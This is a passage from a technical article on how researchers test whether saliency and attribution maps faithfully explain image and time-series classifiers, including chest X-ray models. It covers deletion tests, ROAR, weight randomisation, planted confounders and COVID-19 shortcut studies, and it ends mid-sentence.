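The theorems prove that attributions can mislead people about some models, but a hospital needs to know whether they do so for the model it uses. Researchers can check a heat map from that model by removing inputs or randomising weights, even when nobody knows the right explanation.

### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined two removal tests that are now standard. One of them, the deletion test, removes pixels from most to least important and records the model's score after each step. For example, if a network gives an X-ray a score of 0.9 for pneumonia and two attribution methods rank its pixels differently, the test can compare how the score changes as pixels are removed in each order.

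| Pixels removed | Score, method A | Score, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The result of the test is the area under the curve of scores, and a smaller area is better:

A: 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.30

B: 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1/2) = 0.55

Method A does better because the score falls sharply as soon as its top-ranked pixels disappear. The insertion test instead starts from an image without detail and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better.

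An area is meaningful only when compared with other areas for the same network and image. Take the network that returns 0.9 if it detects either a cloudy lung or a portable-scanner label, and suppose that each fills a quarter of the image. A perfect ranking puts these two quarters first. Removing only one of them doesn't change the score, so the deletion scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with an area of 0.40. No ranking could get a lower area here, yet 0.40 is worse than method A's 0.30. In the insertion test, restoring either quarter raises the score to 0.9, so the same ranking gets an area of 0.80.

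Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test faithfulness rather than plausibility. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road will score well on deletion and insertion but poorly when compared with a person's outline of the car.

Both tests need a replacement for the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the replacement can create false evidence. For example, the network may classify an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. But in a chest X-ray, where air appears black, blackening part of a lung could raise the score for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

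The choice of replacement can also favour certain attribution methods. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the tests, dims random combinations of regions towards black and gives a pixel more importance if the score stays high when that pixel is visible. It therefore measures almost the same thing as a deletion test that uses black. In their example of a goldfish photograph, RISE had a smaller deletion area than Grad-CAM or LIME, which may partly reflect this similarity.

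### Retraining after removal

The main objection to removal tests is that damaging the image may itself lower the score. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

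A steep deletion curve can therefore come from damage to the image alone, whichever pixels are missing. Comparing a method with random deletion only partly solves this problem, because methods damage the image in different ways. Deleting pixels in the order given by a noisy map leaves a speckled image, while following a Grad-CAM map removes compact patches.

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which has four steps:

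1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time, to average out chance differences.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means that the attribution found more important pixels.

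"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR to 18 versions of attribution methods on three sets of photographs, and compared them with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient) did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single gradient. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than the random ranking. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

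These results do not prove that the weaker methods are unfaithful, because ROAR tests newly trained networks rather than the one the attributions explain. If the original network used the cloudy lung and a map correctly highlights it, a network retrained without those pixels can use the scanner label instead and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They recommend removing different fractions of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

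Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show how far the two networks can differ. They generated 16 features that all contained the same strong noise, only four of which also carried a signal about the label. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without a signal first. Removing these features quickly reduced the model's accuracy when it was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until the informative features began to be removed. They conclude that ROAR correctly identified the ranking as bad.

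However, the 12 features were useful to the original model. A linear model can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four, just as the model in the earlier example subtracted exposure from brightness. The original model relied on this subtraction, so its accuracy fell when they were removed, whereas the retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR showed which features were needed to predict the label, while the test without retraining was closer to showing what the original model computed.

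ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs and found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. Blurring the new method's maps brought its result close to Grad-CAM's, although blurring adds no information about the network. This is probably because a retrained network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and the related measure ROAD. Grad-CAM benefits from this bias because its maps are always smooth.

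### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, until no learned weights remained. After each step they recomputed the heat map and measured its similarity to the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

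In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network cannot have learned any real connection between images and labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a saliency map looks the same after training on these, it did not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

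The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backprop did not change in the weight test, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the layers, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also stayed the same. The pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a network or training data.

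In maps made with integrated gradients and with the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the attributions became random almost at once. To see how this can happen, suppose an image has four pixels with values (0, 0, 5, 0), and the gradients are (2, 1, 3, −1) in the trained network and (−1, 4, −2, 1) in the randomised one. Multiplying by the input gives (0, 0, 15, 0) and (0, 0, −10, 0). If a program ignores the signs and rescales each map to a maximum of 1, the two pictures are identical, because only the pixel with a non-zero value can be bright in either.

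### Disputes about the test

Part of the disagreement about integrated gradients comes from this choice of display. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite work showing that the method passes the randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the methods it tested that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation were sensitive to randomisation; Guided Backprop does modify the gradients.

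Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that even Guided Backprop may have failed the weight-randomisation check because of the task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the correct thing to highlight. A network with random weights may also respond to the digit, because nothing else is there. The maps for the trained and random networks would then look alike even if the method were faithful to both.

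To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the untrained one, so both methods passed. They accept that a method must depend on the model, but doubt that this requirement is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones. Chest X-rays may have the same problem as the digits, since the lungs fill much of every image.

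Binder and colleagues found a more basic flaw in how researchers compare the maps. The usual measure is SSIM (structural similarity index measure), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with no common structure. One of its factors compares how the values of maps A and B vary within a small patch:

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

Here var is the variance, cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two maps vary together, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, this factor is about 0.8. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is almost 0. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would therefore get nearly the best possible result. The plain gradient may do well partly because it is noisy.

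A faithful map may also stay partly the same after randomisation. Suppose the early layers of a network do not respond to the black border around an X-ray. The later layers cannot use the border whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should assign it no importance in either case. Binder and colleagues also randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. The network's outputs before and after were still clearly correlated, so its explanations should have been similar too. These arguments apply when some learned layers remain, and are weaker once every weight is random.

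The removal and randomisation tests can also rank methods in opposite orders. Binder and colleagues covered regions with a blurred copy of the image and measured how well each map predicted the effect on the score. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the layers, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Both Guided Backprop and the relevance propagation methods had done worse than the gradient methods in the randomisation test. Rejecting every method that failed randomisation would therefore have excluded those that, by this measure, best predicted what the network responded to.

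### Eight methods on chest X-rays

The best-known medical study to use weight randomisation is *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, in which Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax, with outlines of the affected area, and the other has 14,863 images for detecting pneumonia, with boxes around it. The main networks were accurate, with AUCs of 0.889 and 0.936. Arun and colleagues asked four questions about each method:

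- Do its maps highlight the diseased area?
- Do they change when the weights become random?
- Are they similar for two networks with the same architecture, trained separately?
- Are they similar for two networks with different architectures?

They measured the first with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores roughly the fraction of the image that the marked area covers, which can be very small.

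| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI starts from integrated gradients, sums the attributions in each region of the image and combines the highest-scoring regions. The networks in the last row, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia, were trained on the outlines and boxes themselves, so their better results are unsurprising.

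For the more revealing comparison in the second row, Arun and colleagues averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation data and used the result as the map for every patient. Only XRAI was significantly better than this map at locating either disease, even though the map uses neither the network nor the patient's X-ray. On the pneumonia data, two of the methods located the disease better with a randomly weighted network than with the trained one.

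A map can be faithful even if it localises disease poorly. Arun and colleagues point out that a network might recognise a pneumothorax by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, and much of the tube may lie outside the outline. The results still show that these maps are a poor way to locate the disease, and Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate it instead.

The threshold for the randomisation test was the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the trained network's maps for 50 random pairs of X-rays. A method passed if randomising all the weights changed its maps at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would.

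| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM (threshold) | Result | Pneumonia: SSIM (threshold) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | Fail | 0.173 (0.200) | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | Fail | 0.253 (0.315) | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | Fail | 0.230 (0.212) | Fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | Fail | 0.324 (0.600) | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | Pass | 0.369 (0.542) | Pass |
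| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | Fail | 0.723 (0.646) | Fail |
| Guided Backprop | 0.355 (0.359) | Pass | 0.234 (0.299) | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | Pass | 0.494 (0.564) | Pass |

Five methods failed on the pneumothorax data and two on the pneumonia data. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by only 0.005 and Guided Backprop by 0.004, while the plain gradient failed by only 0.011. The standard deviations ranged from about 0.05 to 0.1, so a different sample of X-rays could easily have reversed these results.

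Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM had failed in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The different threshold may explain part of the discrepancy. Arun and colleagues record a pass for Guided Backprop, but they treat it as a limitation that the method dropped below the threshold only when the weights in the last remaining block of layers were randomised.

They then compared maps from separately trained networks. On the pneumothorax data, the average SSIM for two networks with the same architecture ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, compared with 0.976 for two U-Nets. On the pneumonia data, it ranged from 0.270 for SmoothGrad to 0.836 for XRAI, compared with 0.802 for two RetinaNets. Changing the architecture usually made the maps less similar. XRAI's averages fell to 0.487 on the pneumothorax data and 0.754 on the pneumonia data, still the highest of the eight methods. Some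 of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks.

XRAI's randomisation results make its high stability less impressive. On the pneumothorax data, its maps for a trained network had an SSIM of 0.814 with maps for the same network after randomisation, but 0.643 with maps for another trained network. Much of the similarity must therefore have come from the X-ray and the method rather than from anything the networks had learned.

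All eight methods failed at least one of the four tests, but this does not mean that all eight are unfaithful. Only the randomisation test relates directly to faithfulness, and Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed it on both datasets.

### Other images and architectures

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, repeated the four tests with six of the methods on X-rays of the arm and shoulder. Three radiologists marked abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. The maps' area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, well below the radiologists' own average. The stability tests measured the overlap between two maps, which is the area both highlight divided by the area at least one highlights. Overlap ranged from 0.427 to 0.551 for networks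 with the same architecture and from 0.250 to 0.502 for networks with different architectures.

As in the chest X-ray study, no method passed all four tests. However, five of the six passed the randomisation test, including XRAI and integrated gradients, which had failed it on both chest datasets. Smoothed integrated gradients, which had passed on pneumonia, failed. Only Grad-CAM passed on all three sets of X-rays. A pass therefore applies to a particular combination of method, network, dataset and threshold, and researchers cannot assume that it carries over to another hospital's model.

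Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about removal tests in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026). They compared 11 explanation methods on ordinary photographs and ten sets of medical images, using three networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a transformer, which relates patches across the image to one another; and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. They ranked the methods on six measures, including deletion and insertion, and averaged the ranks.

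SmoothGrad was the best method overall for ResNet-50, Grad-CAM for ViT-Base, and occlusion, which covers one small square at a time, for CLIP. SmoothGrad came close to last on ViT-Base. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on photographs but 7.78 on CT images. The benchmark also includes a version of integrated gradients that follows random paths and is meant as a minimum standard for useful methods. This baseline ranked better than Grad-CAM on the same CT images, with an average of 6.50.

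The measures often gave conflicting results. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM had the best insertion result (0.525), but its deletion area was 0.138, about twice the 0.068 of a variant of integrated gradients. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that its coarse patches restore the score quickly but also contain a lot of irrelevant detail. On ResNet-50, occlusion did poorly on the version of insertion that counts restored pixels (0.248) but well on the version that measures how much information the restored image contains (0.624). Sarpong and Commey likewise observe that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

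The average ranks are therefore hard to interpret. They also combine faithfulness with stability under input noise, so a method can rank higher without describing the network more accurately. The benchmark covers only correctly classified images, many enlarged from low resolution, and leaves out both of its chest X-ray collections because of problems with the data. Its recommendations may not apply to full-size hospital scans.

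### A test on time series

For time series, the deletion test removes time steps instead of pixels. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting*, applied it to a network that predicts grocery sales 16 days ahead from the previous 90 days. The data contain 174,685 series, one for each product in each shop, and Kechyn tested the attributions on 30 chosen at random. Each test removed or restored the inputs in order of importance and compared the results with those from a random order.

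The ranked order beat random order by an average of 0.217 in the deletion test and 0.271 in the insertion test, and both differences were statistically significant. Repeating the tests with five different random samples inside the attribution method barely changed the results. Kechyn calls this the paper's strongest evidence that the attributions reflect what the model does.

The result supports the method on average, but not for every forecast. The standard deviations across the series were 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the differences follow a bell curve, the ranking would do worse than random in about 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion. Kechyn also warns that individual series can differ substantially from the average. A shop manager looking at one forecast could not tell from these results whether its explanation is one of the bad ones.

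It is also unclear which attributions the tests support. Kechyn's main method reveals groups of inputs, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order and records how the forecast changes after each one. But the ranking in the tests appears to come from a SHAP estimator, since Kechyn describes it as depending on a random SHAP sample. If so, the tests provide evidence for the SHAP ranking rather than the groups' contributions.

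Random order is also a weak baseline. A sales forecast probably depends more on last week's sales than on those of three months ago, so ranking the latest days first might beat random order without using the network. Ranking the points of an ECG by signal height could do the same. To show that an attribution contains information about the network, researchers should compare it with simple rankings like these, as Hooker and colleagues did with their edge detector and Arun and colleagues did with their average of the marked areas.

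### How much a pass can support

Some medical studies conclude too much from a passed test. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomised the layers of three networks, found that the Grad-CAM maps changed, and took this as confirmation that the maps give reliable insights into what drives the predictions. The change shows that the maps depend on the weights, so Grad-CAM is not merely acting like an edge detector, but it doesn't show that the highlighted areas raised the score.

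In the earlier example of a feature map with two active cells, Grad-CAM highlighted a cell that lowered the score. Randomising the weights would almost certainly change the Grad-CAM heatmap, so the method would pass the randomisation test despite this error. A removal test could detect the error, because setting that cell to zero would raise the score.

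## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

A removal test can show that one heat map predicts a network's behaviour better than another, but it cannot show what a correct map would look like. Researchers can get a better idea of that by planting a signal in the training data, such as a text tag on the X-rays of patients with one disease. They then confirm that the model relies on the signal and check whether the explanation identifies it.

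### Confirming that the model uses the signal

A planted signal is the right explanation only if the model uses it. Suppose every X-ray with a planted tag also shows an enlarged heart. A network could be accurate by using only the heart, and a saliency map that did not highlight the tag would then be correct.

In *xaitimesynth*, a software package that generates such data for time series, Baer (2026) describes the common assumption that an accurate model probably relies on the planted feature if that feature is the only difference between the classes. The assumption fails if planting the feature accidentally creates a second difference. For instance, adding a tall pulse to the recordings of one class also raises their average, so a network could classify them by the average without locating the pulse.

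Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested directly whether a network relied on a spurious signal, such as a tag in the image. They added the tag to untagged images that the network did not assign to the tagged class, then counted how many switched to that class. The fraction that switched is the "spurious score". They treated a network as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every signal in the study.

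The benchmark in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The planted signal is a coloured square, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. Networks that had learned these signals became less accurate when the researchers assigned the signals at random, which confirmed that the networks relied on them. The researchers then trained networks to keep their attributions on the clothing. On average, this raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy with random signals by at most 1.6 points. An attribution map may therefore stop highlighting a planted signal while the network still depends on it.

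### The right moment in the wrong channels

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 datasets to test attributions for recordings with several channels. Each recording was a table of 50 channels and 50 time steps filled with random fluctuations. They added 1 to a chosen block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They applied ten attribution methods to recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results for models that were over 95% accurate.

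The methods generally found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every channel at those steps. For an ECG, this would be like a map highlighting the right moment in all twelve leads. Doctors would lose useful information, because the leads in which a change appears help them judge which part of the heart is affected.

Ismail and colleagues also gave the same tables to an ordinary image network and to a temporal network that received each table as one long series. The maps from both networks did separate the channels. They concluded that the methods fail when time and channels are separate dimensions of the input, but did not identify the exact mechanism.

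The way temporal networks combine channels may be part of the reason. A filter that covers one time step computes a weighted sum of all the channels, with the same weights at every step. In a network with one such filter, the gradient for channel c at time t is

g(c,t) = s(t) · w(c)

where s(t) is how strongly the score depends on the filter's output at time t, and w(c) is the weight of the channel. Suppose three channels have weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and s(t) is 2 at the moment when the first channel carries the signal. The gradients are then 1.6, 1.4 and 1.8, so the map highlights all three channels.

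This map would misplace the signal but still be correct about the network, because changing any of the three channels at that moment would change the score. A map that omits some of the informative cells can also be correct about the network, since, as Ismail and colleagues point out, a network may not need all of them.

Their remedy masks each time step and measures how much the map changes, does the same for each channel, and multiplies the two results. For the temporal convolutional network, it modestly raised the plain gradient's area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was in the middle of the table and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the block moved between recordings.

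### When deletion scores and known locations disagree

Planted signals can also be used to check the deletion test itself. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated single-channel recordings of 150 time steps. Each contained random noise and, at a random position, one of four shapes (a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend). Both classes in a dataset had the same shape, but in class 1 it was either twice as tall or twice as long as in class 0. The four shapes and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets.

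Baer and colleagues trained two networks on each dataset and explained them with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. They scored the attributions by their overlap with the planted shape, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. They also computed a deletion score, which compares the network's confidence after removing the steps ranked least important with its confidence after removing those ranked most important. This score is high if the attribution correctly identifies which steps affect the network's confidence.

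The two scores often favoured opposite classes. The following results are for occlusion on one of the networks, a ResNet, with waves of different heights and zeros as the replacement value:

| Class | Overlap with the planted wave | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lower wave) | 0.308 | 0.561 |
| 1 (taller wave) | 0.681 | 0.231 |

Averaged over methods and networks, overlap was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the deletion score was better for class 0 in six. Within each class and dataset, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so each score was a weak predictor of the other.

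Baer and colleagues infer that the scores measure different properties. The scores may disagree because both classes contain a wave, so a recording without one belongs to neither class. If the network happens to classify pure noise as "taller wave", deleting a tall wave will not change its output, even if the attribution located the wave perfectly.

Overlap can also mislead. In the dataset with level shifts of different lengths, integrated gradients had an overlap of −0.101 for the longer shift in both networks, which is worse than random. But a network could determine the length from only the two points where the level rises and falls. In that case, an attribution that highlighted only those points would be faithful but score badly. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that models may rely on such change points.

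### Three confounders in chest X-rays

The most relevant planted-signal experiment for comparing the two kinds of explanation is by Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They used X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They added one of three confounders to some of the positive images:

- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
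- bright vertical lines, like those that foreign material in the X-ray equipment can cause
- a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image, which they had seen in many CheXpert images.

The confounder appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and in none of the negative ones. The proportion was the same in the test images as in the training images, so accuracy could not reveal the problem. AUC instead rose with the proportion for all three confounders and was almost 1 at 100%.

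Sun and colleagues explained a standard ResNet-50 with five post-hoc methods: Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates versions of the X-ray that change the prediction. They applied SHAP to image regions instead of single pixels. They compared these methods with Attri-Net, the interpretable-by-design model that classifies a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of the disease.

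They scored each method on up to 100 images whose prediction flipped when they added or removed the confounder. The first measure, confounder sensitivity, is the fraction of the confounder's pixels that fall in the top 10% of pixels in the map. If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.8. The second measure is the correlation between the maps with and without the confounder. It should be low for a model that relies on the confounder, because the explanation should change when the prediction does.

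SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation, with Attri-Net having the best balance overall. The results depended on the confounder. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues suggest that tags are small enough for a single SHAP region to cover easily. In their example with vertical lines, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and Guided Backprop had a similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the confounder.

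This last result is weaker evidence against Guided Backprop than it seems. Sun and colleagues expected a sensitivity of 0 for models trained without a confounder, but they scored only images whose prediction flipped. The tag must have affected those predictions even in such a model, so a faithful map could highlight it. Sensitivity also depends on the confounder's size. If a confounder covers 20% of an image, at most half of it can fit in the top 10% of pixels, so sensitivity cannot exceed 0.5.

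One of the two best explanations in the experiment was post-hoc and the other was built-in, so the results do not clearly favor either kind. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing black box and see Attri-Net's result as support for Rudin's position. That support is limited, because they tested only one interpretable-by-design model. They had planned to include another, CoDA-Net, but dropped it because it needed lengthy tuning for every experiment.

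The comparison also involves two different networks. In the examples with a confounder, SHAP tended to highlight only the confounder, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart. Both explanations could be faithful if the ResNet-50 relied on the confounder alone and Attri-Net used the heart as well.

### Confounders that nobody suspects

Unlike Sun and colleagues, a hospital that buys a model does not know where to look for a confounder. Adebayo and colleagues designed their experiments around this difference. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays from which a network estimated the stage of bone development. As confounders, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, each paired with a single class.

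When an image contained the tag, attributions usually highlighted the tag for the networks that relied on it, but they often did so for normal networks too. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) between the methods' maps for tagged hand X-rays and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
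| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Guided Backprop was the best at finding the tag but the most likely to raise a false alarm. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps were closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for untagged images. They concluded that these maps would not reveal the problem, but their similarity scores support this less clearly. For hand X-rays, the score was 0.75 for Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, which they class as weak similarity. The maps therefore did differ, but a user would have no reason to attribute the difference to a tag. Arun and colleagues found similarly low values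 for pairs of networks trained separately on the same chest X-rays.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), measures how well explanations distinguish networks that rely on a planted signal from those that do not. It concludes that post-hoc explanations often contain this information, but in a form that people cannot see. The information would help a developer who can compare both kinds of network, but not a doctor with a single heat map.

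Rudin had written that people would have noticed confounding in X-ray networks if they had had even a post-hoc explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested a similar idea on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw no explanations gave a median rating of 4 to classifiers that relied on a planted signal. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible signals. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and saw results from TCAV, a post-hoc method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. Without a warning, explanations made participants more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier.

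A built-in explanation of the whole model could avoid having to pick the right image. In the 2024 version of *Attri-Net*, Sun and colleagues planted the tag "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays with cardiomegaly and then examined the model's typical map for each disease. The tag was clearly visible in the map for cardiomegaly and faintly visible in the one for oedema, a build-up of fluid, although they had not planted it for that disease. They suggest that the model had learned to use the tag for oedema too because the two conditions often occur together. The result is promising, but the researchers knew what they had planted and did not test whether other people would notice it.

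Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) also focus mainly on false alarms in *Feature salience*. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained three groups of networks. In the first group's training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the second group's, half of each had it, and in the third group's, none did. The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs, so these networks clearly relied on it.

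On watermarked test images, five attribution methods gave the marked area about twice the average importance per pixel in all three groups. Whether an image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training or equally common in both classes explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector and image brightness showed much the same pattern as the attributions.

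Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow conspicuous features of the image and depend little on what the network has learned. But some of the highlighting may be faithful. The networks that had never seen a watermark had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so the watermark did affect their output. The second group may have had to detect the watermark to cancel its effect, like the model that subtracted exposure from brightness. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions, which might have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog". Even so, a user who sees a highlighted tag cannot conclude that the model uses it as evidence for the disease.

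### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Post-hoc maps have helped to expose confounders that nobody planted. Early in the pandemic, many studies reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington suspected that these networks had learned something other than signs of the disease. The positive images often came from one collection and the negative images from another, so a network could be accurate just by recognising the collection.

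The researchers trained their own networks using the published methods. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the networks' accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. Heat maps often highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, either along with the lungs or instead of them.

Besides using the maps, the team tested the networks on altered X-rays. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team swapped the text markers between positive and negative X-rays and found that the networks' performance depended on the markers. They also used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These images usually fooled the original networks, which confirmed that the changed features affected their predictions.

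The maps were useful because they suggested what to test. The drop at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the edited images showed that the text markers were part of the cause. The researchers had good reason to suspect a confounder from the start, unlike the participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues who had received no warning. Janizek adds that such a system can seem to work well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

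### From visible markers to diffuse signals

A second COVID-19 study, *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022), shows how maps can point to the wrong remedy. The researchers trained networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another. When they switched the sources in the test data, four networks identified only 4% to 8% of the patients with COVID-19. The maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including places where text or symbols can appear.

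Dhont and colleagues then blacked out everything outside the lungs and retrained the networks, which barely changed the results. On one widely used collection, a network called VGG19 had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.85 before masking, and 0.97 and 0.80 afterwards. On images from another collection, the version trained on masked images had a precision of only 0.61 and a recall of 0.43. Dhont and colleagues concluded that the bias came from overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise, and not from text.

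The experiment shows that removing the text would not have solved the problem. It does not prove that the original networks did not use the text, because the retrained networks may have used a different cue from the original ones, as can happen in ROAR.

A heat map is poorly suited to showing a signal that covers the whole image. Suppose a network uses nothing except the average brightness of an X-ray with N pixels:

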